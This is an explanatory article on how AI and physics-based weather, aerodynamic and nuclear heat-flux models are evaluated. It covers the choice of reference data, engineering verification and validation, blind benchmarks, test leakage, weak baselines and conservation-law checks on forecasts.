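Satellites cover the oceans that stations miss, but a satellite measurement can combine several things that a model predicts separately. In 2021 ECMWF changed how its physics-based model handles clouds. The model's errors in cloud cover increased when scored against station reports, but its predictions of sunlight improved. Haiden and colleagues explain that changes in the amount of cloud and in its thickness had offset each other. A forecaster using only station reports would have thought the upgrade a failure, while relying only on satellite measurements of reflected sunlight could have hidden the problem with cloud cover.

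### ECMWF's two systems

ECMWF's figure of 5–15% smaller errors for AI compares its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), with its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Away from the surface, AI models lead by about a third of a day in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, similar to the IFS's lead over other centres' physics-based models. Haiden and colleagues add that the AI models' lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on more recent analyses.

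A shared record can't account for all of this lead, because part of it remains when forecasts are scored against weather stations instead. Haiden reports ensemble errors up to 15% smaller for AIFS for near-surface temperature, scored against stations, and up to 10% smaller for temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, scored against the analysis. But AIFS's single forecast did worse than the IFS at mountain stations in winter, probably because its grid points are about 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 for the IFS. Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's member states likewise found that AIFS improved wind forecasts more over flat terrain.

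An independent comparison of near-surface wind forecasts found the opposite. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, collected ensemble forecasts from the AIFS and the IFS for July to November 2025, and readings from 9,246 stations. They scored forecasts from the last 79 days, up to 15 days ahead. The IFS was better at every lead time. Overall, the uncorrected AIFS ensemble scored about 4% worse on the continuous ranked probability score, and its median forecast had an average error about 3% larger.

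However, both uncorrected ensembles scored worse than a baseline that used the last 50 wind readings at each station. The baseline includes no information about tomorrow's weather, but its readings reflect whether the station stands on a windy ridge or behind a wood.

The two researchers then applied a standard statistical correction. For each station and lead time, they replaced the ensemble with a bell curve cut off at zero, since wind speed can't be negative. The curve's centre and variance (before the cut) were:

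centre = a + b² × (ensemble mean)

variance = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

They chose *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to give the best scores over the previous 60 days. For example, if a station always reads 2 metres per second below the forecast, a negative value of *a* removes the difference.

After correction, both systems beat the baseline up to day 11, and most of the gap between them disappeared. The IFS remained significantly better up to day 4 and again at day 15. AIFS was slightly ahead from day 5 to day 12, but not significantly. A second correction method gave similar results, with a somewhat larger advantage for the IFS.

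Much of the original IFS lead therefore came from regular local errors that past readings can remove. Kocsis and Baran suggest that the coarser AIFS grid may be partly responsible. Which result matters depends on the user. A wind farm with years of its own measurements can correct either forecast, so it should compare the corrected scores. The uncorrected scores are more relevant to a hiker on a pass with no weather station, who has to use the forecast as issued.

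ECMWF's developers had earlier found AIFS significantly better than the IFS for station winds in the tropics and the rest of the northern hemisphere, but worse in the rest of the southern hemisphere. They used forecasts from February to September 2024 and a different, possibly more evenly spread, set of stations. The same two systems can therefore rank differently even against two sets of direct observations. The later study isn't conclusive, because it covers only one autumn and the first version of the AIFS ensemble.

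### Rankings that reverse

Weather centres often score their forecasts against their own analyses, so the second term of the formula is not the same for every model. Haiden and colleagues give an example involving only physics-based models. For low-level tropical winds two days ahead, ECMWF had the smallest overall error against observations, but it didn't lead when each centre used its own analysis. A smooth analysis contains fewer small features for a forecast to get wrong, so a centre with smooth analyses and forecasts can get a better score without predicting the wind any better.

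The same problem affects comparisons with AI models. Gupta and colleagues found that small changes in how forecasts are scored can shift a model's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, and they equate a 24-hour gain with a decade of traditional model development. One cause is the misuse of proper scoring rules to compare forecasts that are scored against different records of the outcome. Those scores aren't comparable, and the forecast scored against the blurrier record, usually the AI model's, gets an unfair advantage.

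Using one analysis for every model doesn't guarantee a fair result either. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) looked at how fast temperature falls with height, which affects whether air can rise and form storms, and compared the range of values in each model's 2020 forecasts with the range in ERA5. Five days ahead, Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather was closer to ERA5 than the IFS was, with a distance of 0.0011 on the paper's scale against 0.0024. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics solver with machine learning, was also closer than the IFS. But the IFS beat the AI models when its own analysis was the reference.

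The original ranking has been called an artefact of the evaluation. That seems right, but the new ranking is open to the same objection. Pangu-Weather was trained on ERA5, and the IFS won when scored against an analysis that it helps produce. Scoring both models against temperature readings from weather balloons would be a better way to decide between them.

Disagreement between the analyses matters more for rare events. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted how often land temperatures in 2022 exceeded the local maximum for 1979–2017. ERA5 had 622,799 such cases and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. AI models further trained on operational analyses beat the IFS when scored against those analyses, but not consistently when scored against ERA5. A model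 trained on ERA5 alone, tested on 2020, showed the opposite pattern. To resolve the conflict, the researchers scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and the further-trained models again predicted record heat better than the IFS.

### Changing the analysis under the models

The analysis is also the starting point for most AI forecasts, so an AI model's score partly reflects the older system that supplies its input. ECMWF had a chance to test this dependence in early 2026, while preparing an IFS upgrade that changed how it modeled the ocean and sea ice.

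*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes the trial. From 21 January to 20 March, ECMWF started AIFS and four outside AI models from the new analysis. It then compared their scores with those of the same models started from the old one. ECMWF scored each set of forecasts against the analysis it had started from for conditions above the surface, and against weather station readings for surface weather.

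The upgrade made the IFS's own forecasts more accurate, but it didn't help any of the AI models. Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet did about as well as before, while Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS did worse. GraphCast's forecasts, for example, became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia. The three models that did worse had all been fine-tuned, which means they were given a final round of training to adapt them to newer data. This had made their forecasts better, but also more sensitive to the exact characteristics of the analysis.

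The trial changed the forecasts' starting point and, above the surface, also the record they were scored against. A worse score above the surface might therefore have reflected only the change of record. The station scores help to rule this out, because they followed a similar pattern and were measured against a record that hadn't changed.

ECMWF stopped running the four outside models in real time when the upgrade took effect in May. The trial prompted the decision, but there were other reasons. Aurora and Pangu-Weather didn't forecast rain, the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to newer models, and other weather services now publish AI forecasts of their own.

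Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, had only five months of the new analyses for retraining AIFS. When they used these alone in a final stage of training, the model either overfitted or learned too little, so they mixed in older analyses.

Even then, the verdict on the new version depended on the reference. When each version was scored against the analysis it had started from, the new one's errors in Arctic near-surface temperature were 30% larger. That figure alone might have led a forecaster to reject a useful upgrade, but the two versions had different targets because the new analysis treats snow on sea ice differently. When both started from the new analysis and were scored against it, the new version did better overall. When they were scored against observations, the losses in near-surface temperature were less evident.

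### Withholding observations

An analysis can also change because observations go missing, for instance when a satellite fails. Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in ECMWF's *A comparison of observing system experiments*, tested this by withholding one type of observation at a time: all "conventional" data (from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys), satellite microwave measurements, satellite infrared measurements, or measurements of how the atmosphere bends satellite navigation signals. Each time, the IFS produced new analyses from the remaining data, and both systems made ten-day forecasts from them. The experiments covered June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023.

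The reference was the operational analysis, made separately with all the observations. Errors in an analysis and in a short forecast may be related, so the researchers looked only at forecasts for two or more days ahead.

Both systems got worse, AIFS generally more than the IFS. In five-day forecasts of high-level tropical winds, removing conventional, microwave or infrared data increased AIFS's errors by at least twice the percentage it increased the IFS's. Outside the tropics, AIFS's largest losses were about six hours of skill at day five, from removing conventional data in the northern hemisphere and microwave data in the southern.

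AIFS is more sensitive partly because it adds less error of its own, so a poor starting point matters more. The percentages exaggerate this effect. If the error added by a poorer starting point is small and unrelated to the existing error, a system whose errors start out 25% smaller will show a percentage increase about 1.8 times as large. The altered analyses also no longer resemble the data AIFS was trained on. Without conventional observations, their average sea-level pressure fell by up to 2 hectopascals at high latitudes. Bormann and colleagues suspect this mismatch may be the dominant cause. They haven't retrained AIFS on the altered analyses, which would help separate the two causes.

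With all observations available, AIFS led the IFS at day five by about half a day in the northern hemisphere and a full day in the southern, outside the tropics. On these figures, AIFS without any data from weather stations, balloons or aircraft would still have beaten the IFS with all of it. But the comparison favoured AIFS. The IFS ran on a 27-kilometre grid instead of its usual 9-kilometre one to save computing time. The developers had also fine-tuned this version of AIFS on operational analyses from January 2016 to January 2023, including most of those used as ground truth in the test.

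An AI model that doesn't use a physics-based analysis can be more sensitive to missing observations. ECMWF's experimental model, which works from observations alone, lost far more skill than the physics-based IFS when some observations were withheld. In a very early version, the loss was up to a hundred times as large.

### An independent reference

The reference should be independent of both the AI model's training data and the model it is compared with. Most AI models are trained on ERA5, so it fails the first condition for them. When AIFS is compared with the IFS, ECMWF's operational analysis fails both conditions, because AIFS trained on it and the IFS helps to produce it.

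Station readings are more independent, though not completely, since both analyses draw on many of them. This does little harm when a forecast made on Monday is scored against a reading taken on Friday, which no model could have seen. Training directly on a station's past readings is a bigger concern, because the model may learn the quirks of that site and then do worse at other sites. Developers can check for this by keeping some stations out of training, as DeepMind did for WeatherNext 3.

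Over the oceans and high in the atmosphere, direct observations are often so sparse that evaluators need an analysis. They should then score every model against the same analysis and repeat the comparison with one from another centre. If the ranking reverses, they should treat it as undecided until they have enough direct observations to settle it.

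## Testing engineering models on experiments they have not seen

Engineers can run an experiment to find out which of two models is right, whereas meteorologists can't stage a storm. An aircraft designer, for example, can put a scale model in a wind tunnel, set the air speed and measure the forces on it. But experiments are expensive, so engineers run only a few and rely on predictions for everything else. Developers also want to use those few experiments to build and tune their models, and a measurement used to build or tune a model is poor evidence of how well that model predicts.

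### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a program's calculations separately from validating its predictions against experiments, because a program can solve the wrong equations accurately. Eça and Hoekstra (2013), in *Verification and validation for marine applications of CFD*, give the example of a program that calculates the flow behind a ship's hull with equations that leave out friction. An engineer could repeat the calculation on finer grids until it settled on an answer, showing that the program solves its equations accurately, but the predicted flow at the propeller would still be wrong.

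The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines validation as assessing whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the prediction, where the model's intended use determines the tolerance.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a procedure for comparing a simulation with an experiment. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) is usually known as V&V 20, though ASME (2026) now calls it VVUQ 20. The procedure starts from the comparison error, E:

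E = simulation − measurement

Part of this difference may have nothing to do with the model's equations. The grid may be too coarse, someone may have entered a slightly wrong air speed or wing shape, and the instruments have errors of their own. If these three sources are independent, their uncertainties combine as follows:

U = √(U_numerical² + U_input² + U_measurement²)

The error from the model itself then lies between E − U and E + U, with 95% confidence if the engineer states each of the three uncertainties at that level.

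Suppose a program calculates a drag coefficient of 0.300 for a wing and the wind tunnel gives 0.290, so the comparison error E is 0.010. The numerical uncertainty is 0.003, the input uncertainty 0.002 and the measurement uncertainty 0.004. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.0054. E is larger than that, so uncertainty doesn't explain it. The model overestimates the drag coefficient by somewhere between 0.0046 and 0.0154.

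Squaring the uncertainties before adding them gives the largest one extra weight. Halving the input uncertainty would reduce the total only to 0.0051, while halving the measurement uncertainty would reduce it to 0.0041. An engineer who wants a more precise test of this model should therefore spend money on the wind tunnel first.

Engineers also quote standard uncertainties, which are about half as large as 95% ones, so the figures are easy to misread. ASME's worked example uses standard uncertainties and doubles the combined value. If the three figures above were standard uncertainties, the interval would run from −0.0008 to 0.0208, and the experiment would no longer show that the model is wrong.

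Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure estimates the size of the model's error and is not a pass/fail test. The model in the example is accurate enough for a designer who needs drag to within 10%, but not within 1%. Treating the procedure as pass/fail would also make sloppy work an advantage, because almost any model passes when U is large.

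Eça and Hoekstra give real cases of this from a workshop where several teams simulated air or water flowing over a downward step. The flow separates from the surface at the edge of the step and reattaches downstream, at a distance of 6.26 step heights in the experiment. Each program used a turbulence model, which is a simplified description of turbulence. The table shows three of the results, in step heights.

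| Program and turbulence model | Predicted distance | Size of comparison error | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUENT, standard k–ε | 5.55 | 0.71 | 1.36 |
| CADYF, standard k–ε | 5.47 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| PARNASSOS, Spalart–Allmaras | 6.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

FLUENT's result would pass a naive test because the error is smaller than the uncertainty. CADYF's result would fail, although it used the same turbulence model as FLUENT and gave nearly the same answer, because that team had calculated it much more precisely. PARNASSOS's result would also fail, although it is by far the closest of the three.

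### Why more simulations cannot settle it

A machine-learned surrogate doesn't solve equations, so verification in the engineers' sense doesn't directly apply to it. The nearest equivalent is to compare the surrogate with new runs of the simulation it imitates. This is a useful check on whether training worked but, as with climate surrogates, any improvement on the simulation counts as an error.

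A surrogate could in principle be more accurate than the simulation it was trained on, for instance by averaging out scattered numerical errors, but scoring it against that simulation would hide the improvement. If a wing's true drag coefficient is 0.290 and the simulation gives 0.300, a surrogate that predicts 0.291 scores worse than one that predicts 0.300. Ten thousand more runs of the same simulation would not change this ranking.

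Using other people's simulations doesn't help much either. Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation*, collected published calculations of the drag on a circular cylinder, a standard problem in fluid dynamics. At one flow condition, the answers ranged from 0.6 to 1.8. Methods that calculate more of the turbulence directly agreed with each other no better than simpler ones did. An engineer who scored a surrogate against these simulations could make it look excellent or terrible by choosing which ones to use.

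Pereira and colleagues propose a way to check a simulation when no experiment is available. The engineer makes the grid finer while keeping the turbulence model fixed, then makes the program calculate more of the turbulence directly, and checks whether the answer settles. It should settle near the truth, because in the limit the program solves the basic equations of fluid motion, which physicists trust, without approximation. A neural network has no comparable setting, because making it larger or training it for longer brings it closer to its training data, including any errors in it.

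Model discrepancy is the difference between a model and the real system. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* notes that it is sometimes the largest source of uncertainty in a prediction and is hard to estimate without physical observations.

### Correcting a surrogate in the wind tunnel

A few measurements can sometimes correct a surrogate that learned from thousands of simulations. In *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*, Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026) first trained a neural network on about 2,300 simulations of the wing and body of a NASA research aircraft. The simulations covered different wing shapes, speeds of Mach 0.70 and 0.85, and angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) from 0° to 4°. The surrogate reproduced the simulated lift, drag and pitching moment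 almost perfectly. But the pressures it predicted differed from those measured in a wind tunnel, particularly near the shock wave that forms on the wing at these speeds.

The measurements came from pressure-sensitive paint, a coating that lets cameras map the pressure over a whole surface. NASA had tested nine angles at each of the two speeds, which gave 18 pressure maps. The researchers froze the surrogate and trained a small second network on 14 of these maps. For each patch of the wing, the second network takes the surrogate's internal description of the flow, plus the speed and angle, and predicts the pressure the paint would show.

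At the two held-out angles, 1.5° and 3.0°, the corrected predictions were off by an average of 2.3–2.7% of the measured pressure range. That range runs from the lowest to the highest pressure anywhere on the wing, so a few extreme points make the percentages look small. The average error in pressure coefficient was 0.059–0.070, a little above the 0.05 threshold the researchers use to map where prediction and measurement disagree.

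Only the 3.0° angle gives a strict test. The main text describes the maps at both angles as withheld for testing, but the appendix lists the 1.5° maps as validation data. In machine learning, this usually means that developers consult the data while choosing settings or comparing versions. The 3.0° maps were not used this way, and the errors on them were 2.3% at Mach 0.70 and 2.7% at Mach 0.85, about the same as at 1.5°. Using the 1.5° maps for validation therefore probably did little to lower the reported errors, though two pressure maps are a small sample.

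To check whether they needed a neural network, the researchers also tried interpolating between the measured maps at neighbouring angles. The corrected surrogate did better in all four cases. At Mach 0.85 and 3.0°, it accounted for 95% of the variation in pressure across the wing, compared with 76% for interpolation. The shock wave moves quickly with angle at this speed, so blending two neighbouring maps puts it in the wrong place. A tougher comparison would have been with an older method that estimates the gap between simulation and measurement at the neighbouring angles and adds it to the simulation. The study discusses such corrections but doesn't report a score for one.

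The ground truth also has problems. The raw paint data did not include positions on the wing, so the researchers had to reconstruct these, transfer the readings to the simulation's grid and smooth them. They used the same processing for training and for scoring. If this processing shifts the pressures systematically, the network learns the shift and is scored as accurate for reproducing it, much as an AI weather model is for reproducing the errors of ERA5. V&V 20 would also require comparing the remaining error with an uncertainty for the paint readings. The study doesn't do this, so readers can't tell how much of the error comes from the network.

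The wind-tunnel wing also bends, whereas the simulations assumed a rigid wing. Published measurements at Mach 0.85 show a bend of about 25 millimetres at the tip, with a twist of about half a degree. The correction probably accounts for some of this bending as well as the simulation's real errors. A full-size aircraft bends differently, so an engineer who used the correction to predict the pressures on one would partly be correcting for the bending of the wind-tunnel model. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate these causes, and that they have tested it on only one shape and at two speeds.

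All five researchers work for Luminary AI, and the study uses the company's simulation software and dataset. They therefore have an interest in showing that a surrogate trained on these simulations can be made to match reality. But the NASA measurements are public, so a competitor could repeat the test.

### Predicting when boiling stops cooling

The wind-tunnel study doesn't compare its network with the best conventional method. Nuclear engineering provides better evidence for that comparison. Water flowing past a hot fuel rod cools it very effectively by boiling, but only up to a heat load called the critical heat flux. Above that limit, boiling no longer cools the rod properly, so its temperature can rise sharply and it may fail. Designers have to keep reactors safely below the limit, so an inaccurate prediction either makes a reactor less safe or restricts its power unnecessarily.

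Physics-based models of the critical heat flux are not accurate enough for reactor design, because engineers still don't fully understand the processes involved. Engineers instead rely on formulas and tables fitted to measurements. With the best-known table, from 2006, an engineer looks up the critical heat flux by pressure, flow rate and steam quality (roughly, the fraction of the flow that is steam), then corrects it for tube width. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* that the table's typical error is nearly 39%, and they call its accuracy insufficient for many applications.

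*Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data for Phase II* (2025) describes a contest organised by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Earlier studies had mostly been isolated demonstrations on limited or proprietary data, according to the paper. The agency gave every team the same 24,579 measurements from experiments on water flowing through heated vertical tubes. The measurements came from 59 sources and spanned 60 years. The teams also had to submit predictions for a blind set of further experiments, whose results only the organisers knew.

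*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presents preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. The blind set had 560 measurements, about 250 of them outside the range of the training data. Inside that range, the best models' errors were two to three times smaller than the lookup table's. For tubes wider than any in the training data, they were up to two times smaller. Most of the models were neural networks, but models built from decision trees (sequences of yes/no questions about the inputs) generally did better.

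This is good evidence that learned models can beat a standard engineering method on real measurements. The developers could not have tuned their models to the blind results, and the lead is large. Several things limit what an engineer can conclude from it, though:

- The figures describe the best models, and the organisers identified these only after scoring all 48. An engineer who had picked one in advance might have done worse.
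- The lookup table is not the most accurate tool available. Reactor designers use formulas fitted to their own fuel designs over a narrow range of conditions, and the contest did not include these.
- The experiments used single, evenly heated tubes, whereas a reactor has bundles of rods that heat unevenly.
- Most of the models received the steam quality at the point where cooling failed. A designer doesn't know this in advance and has to work it out together with the critical heat flux.

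The organisers added a check that needs no measurements. They asked each team to vary one input, such as pressure, in 15 equal steps while holding the others fixed, and looked for implausible jumps or wiggles in the predictions. Most models showed no obvious signs of overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold generally), though a few predicted no change where there should have been one. The models' predictions mostly matched where there were measurements but varied widely where there were none. This happened even at some conditions inside the nominal range of the data, since an input can lie between the lowest and highest values in a database and still be far from any experiment.

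The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* page gives the end of 2026 as the publication date for the full results. A second phase will extend the tests to ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes, and eventually to rod bundles. Entries for the first part of this phase are due in September 2027.

### How held-out tests fail

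The simplest way to make a held-out test is to set aside a random part of the data. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025), for example, tested its models on 2,458 cases, a tenth of the database that the contest used. But experiments come in series. Someone sets up a tube, takes a reading, increases the flow a little and takes another. A random split divides such a series between the training and test data, so many test cases are nearly identical to training cases.

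The first five readings in the database show how much neighbouring readings can help a prediction. They come from one tube at one pressure and one inlet temperature, with the flow increasing each time. A random split might withhold the third reading, 978 kilowatts per square metre, and keep its neighbours, 757 at a lower flow and 1,325 at a higher one. A straight line between them gives 1,026, which is only 5% too high. This prediction requires only interpolation, so its accuracy is not evidence of how well the same method would work on a new tube in another laboratory.

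Splitting the data by laboratory or by apparatus would give a more reliable test. One source supplied 5,252 of the 24,579 readings, so a random tenth would contain about 525 of them and leave some 4,700 from the same source for training. The contest's blind set avoids this problem because its four groups of measurements come from outside the database. The best models' errors were three to five times smaller than the lookup table's on the public data, but only two to three times smaller on blind cases within the same range. Some of that drop may come from differences between the two sets of experiments, but a drop would also be expected if familiarity with the public data had made the models look more accurate than they are.

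Inputs can also give away the answer. Steam quality is not something the experimenters measured directly. They calculated it from the heat that had gone into the water, and this depends on the critical heat flux, the very quantity that the models have to predict. All the heat that enters through the wall of the tube has to leave with the water, so:

critical heat flux = flow × tube width × heat gained per kilogram / (4 × tube length)

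In the second reading, the flow was 142.7 kilograms per second per square metre, and the tube was 0.004 metres wide and 0.396 metres long. Each kilogram of water needed 317 kilojoules to reach boiling point. The quality at the outlet was 0.79, and turning that share of a kilogram into steam took another 1,784 kilojoules. The formula gives 757 kilowatts per square metre, exactly the recorded value. A model that had all these inputs could score almost perfectly by learning this formula, without learning anything about when boiling fails. Le Corre and colleagues therefore told teams that used the quality to leave out at least one of the formula's other inputs, and most left out the inlet temperature.

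Even a clean test set becomes less reliable the more often a team uses it to choose between models. Suppose 50 equally good models each have a true error of 10%, and chance shifts each model's measured error by about half a percentage point. The best of the 50 will typically score just under 9%, so a team that tries 50 versions and reports the best one will report an improvement that doesn't exist. Chance variation of this size couldn't produce the twofold or threefold lead in the heat-flux contest, but many published improvements are much smaller.

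Physics-based models can be abused in the same way. Eça and Hoekstra calculated one component of a tanker's resistance using the same equations but different grids and different settings of a single numerical method, and their answers ranged from 0.70 to 1.71 thousandths. Someone who already knows the experimental result can often find a combination of grid and settings that matches it, but such a match is no evidence that the model will predict the next ship's resistance.

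A test can also mislead if it compares the new method with a weak competitor. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and claimed to beat a standard numerical method. They judged that 60 of the articles used a weak baseline. A typical mistake is to compare speeds at different levels of accuracy. Suppose a neural network produces an answer with a 1% error in a hundredth of a second, while a conventional program takes ten seconds to reach a 0.001% error. The network is a thousand times faster in that comparison, but if the conventional program can reach a 1% error in a twentieth of a second by using a coarser grid, the network is only five times faster at equal accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim recommended comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and using an efficient conventional method as the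 baseline.

Their figure describes research published before the heat-flux results and the wind-tunnel study, and it concerns speed more than agreement with experiments. It is still a good reason to ask what baseline a new model has beaten. An earlier study, *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019), compared the lookup table with two kinds of learned model on 1,865 measurements. The learned models did far better for heated plates, but the table was a weak baseline there because it was made for tubes. The table did marginally better for tubes, but it had an unfair advantage because most of those measurements had gone into making it, while the learned models had to predict readings withheld from their training.

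Biologists have avoided most of these problems with the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape by experiment can take months or years. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose unpublished shapes they have just found or are about to find. Teams receive only the sequence of each chain and must submit a predicted shape by a deadline. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental shapes without knowing which team made which. No team can train on the answers or try 50 versions against them, and all the teams predict the same proteins, so each can be measured against its best rival. When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 in 2020, biologists who had seen decades of slow progress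 accepted the result almost at once. The heat-flux contest is less strict because North Carolina State University both helps to run it and submitted a model. CASP depends on laboratories that keep finding new shapes and are willing to hold them back for a few months.

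## Checking forecasts against conservation laws and physical balances

Engineers and meteorologists can use physical laws to reject some forecasts without testing the model on a new experiment or waiting for the weather. If the atmosphere in a forecast for next Tuesday contains a smaller mass of dry air than today's, the forecast is wrong somewhere, because air can't vanish. This check, which Ben-Bouallègue calls falsification, doesn't show where the mistake is or whether it matters to the forecast's users.

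How much a violation proves depends on the rule. The total mass of dry air in the atmosphere is effectively constant over a ten-day forecast, so any drift in it is an error. The balance between wind and pressure is only approximate, and real storms depart from it. Meteorologists have observed that small weather features hold a consistent share of the energy and can partly explain why, so a departure from that share is more a warning sign than proof of an error.

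The test suite *PhysMetrics.Weather* covers all of these. Kasteleyn and colleagues applied it to ten-day forecasts starting at midnight Universal Time on every day of 2020. They tested three purely data-driven AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi), the hybrid NeuralGCM and ECMWF's physics-based IFS.

### Weighing the air

To find the mass of dry air, Kasteleyn and colleagues add up the columns of air above every cell of the forecast grid:

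M = sum over all cells of A × (p / g − w)

- A is the area of the cell in square metres.
- p is the air pressure at the surface, which is the weight of the air above each square metre.
- g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Dividing by it turns weight into mass.
- w is the mass of water vapour above each square metre. It has to come off because water enters the air by evaporation and leaves it as rain.

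At sea level p is typically about 101,300 pascals, so p / g is about 10,330 kilograms per square metre. If w is 25 kilograms per square metre, the remaining 10,305 kilograms or so are dry air.

The researchers then fit a straight line to M over the length of the forecast and express its slope, which should be zero, as a percentage of the starting mass per day. Over ten days, GraphCast lost 0.0031% a day, Pangu-Weather gained 0.0023%, and the IFS gained 0.0003%. GraphCast's loss adds up to about 1.6 trillion tonnes of air. Spread over the globe, that lowers surface pressure by about 0.3 hectopascals out of 1,000, too little for a forecaster to notice on a weather map.

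Drifts this small are sensitive to how the researchers calculate them. For models that predict only sea-level pressure, they estimate the surface pressure from a standard temperature profile. When they tried this on the IFS, its drift over the first 12 hours rose from 0.0004% to 0.0144% a day, though its ten-day drift stayed at 0.0003%. Only drifts over longer periods are therefore worth interpreting. The test also measures only the global total, so it would miss a model that instantly moved air from Siberia to the Pacific.

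NeuralGCM's drift was almost zero, at 0.0001% a day, but this shows very little about NeuralGCM. The archive held no surface pressure for that model, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's pressure for the same hour. Water vapour is only about a quarter of a percent of the column, so nearly all of the mass they calculated came from ERA5. They acknowledge the problem but argue that long-term trends are robust because the same substitution hardly changed the IFS's result. But the IFS barely drifts, so its result can't show whether the substitution would hide drift in a model that does drift.

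### Water and energy

The amount of water vapour in the air changes naturally, so the correct drift isn't zero. Kasteleyn and colleagues subtract the trend in ERA5 over the same days:

water drift = 100 × (model's trend / model's starting mass − ERA5's trend / ERA5's starting mass)

They treat energy the same way, adding up the heat in the air, its gravitational energy, the heat stored in water vapour and the energy of the wind. The table shows the ten-day drifts in percent per day.

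| | IFS | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 |
| Water vapour, relative to ERA5 | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Total energy, relative to ERA5 | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | +0.003 |

By day ten, GraphCast's forecasts contained nearly 2% more water vapour than ERA5, and Pangu-Weather's contained nearly 3% less. The physics-based IFS also drifted, losing vapour more than half as fast as GraphCast gained it and losing energy about four times as fast as GraphCast lost it. Kasteleyn and colleagues expected some loss because the developers of operational models aim for accurate forecasts over days rather than budgets that balance over long periods.

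The water and energy figures aren't strict tests of conservation laws. Correcting ERA5 with new observations adds or removes some water and heat, so a model that conserved both perfectly could still drift relative to it. A strict test for water would check whether the change in vapour equals evaporation minus precipitation, but the archive didn't have those quantities for every model. Using ECMWF's own analysis as the reference instead barely changed any of the ten-day drifts, though it reversed the ranking for stability.

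### Why forecasts lose their detail

Kasteleyn and colleagues also split the wind at an altitude of about five and a half kilometres into waves of different lengths and measured the energy at each wavelength. A forecast's effective resolution is the wavelength at which its energy falls below half of ERA5's. GraphCast's was 320 kilometres after 12 hours, 870 after five days and 1,127 after ten. Pangu-Weather's went from 269 to 505 kilometres. The IFS stayed at 112 kilometres throughout, the finest its grid allowed in this test.

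The choice of a 50% threshold can change how the models rank. At that threshold, NeuralGCM's effective resolution stayed at 315 kilometres, the limit of its coarser grid, and so was finer than Pangu-Weather's at day ten. At a 90% threshold, NeuralGCM's effective resolution would be 2,502 kilometres and Pangu-Weather's 1,668.

The loss of detail comes from training, which rewards a blurred average of the possible outcomes, like the forecast of 20 metres per second for the port where the wind would be either 10 or 30. A kilogram of air has 50 joules of kinetic energy at 10 metres per second and 450 at 30, for an average of 250. At the average speed of 20, it has only 200. So a forecast that averages the possibilities will have too little energy even if every possibility is physically sound. But if each possible forecast contains the right amount of air, so does their average. Smoothing can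 therefore explain the energy missing from GraphCast's forecasts at small scales, but not the missing air.

### Wind, pressure and temperature

Away from the equator, the force from pressure differences and the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation nearly cancel in large weather systems. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. It ties the wind to the pressure map:

wind speed = g × s / f

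Here s is the slope of a surface of constant pressure, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. If the surface drops by 100 metres over 500 kilometres at 45 degrees north, f is about 0.000103 per second, and the wind should blow at about 19 metres per second.

Kasteleyn and colleagues calculate this wind across the grid, except in a band around the equator, and measure how far the forecast wind departs from it. They subtract the same figure for ERA5, because real winds depart from balance too. FuXi's excess was 4.9 metres per second after 12 hours, 16.7 after five days and 28.8 after ten. At day ten, the excess was 2.1 for GraphCast, 1.8 for Pangu-Weather and 0.2 for the IFS.

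FuXi's result is the most damaging in the study. Its mismatch of 29 metres per second is as large as the wind speed in a violent storm. Noise is a likelier cause than averaging, which can't explain the mismatch because departures from balance tend to cancel when forecasts are averaged. Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect that FuXi's output contains artificial noise from one grid point to the next, which would create steep false slopes in the pressure field.

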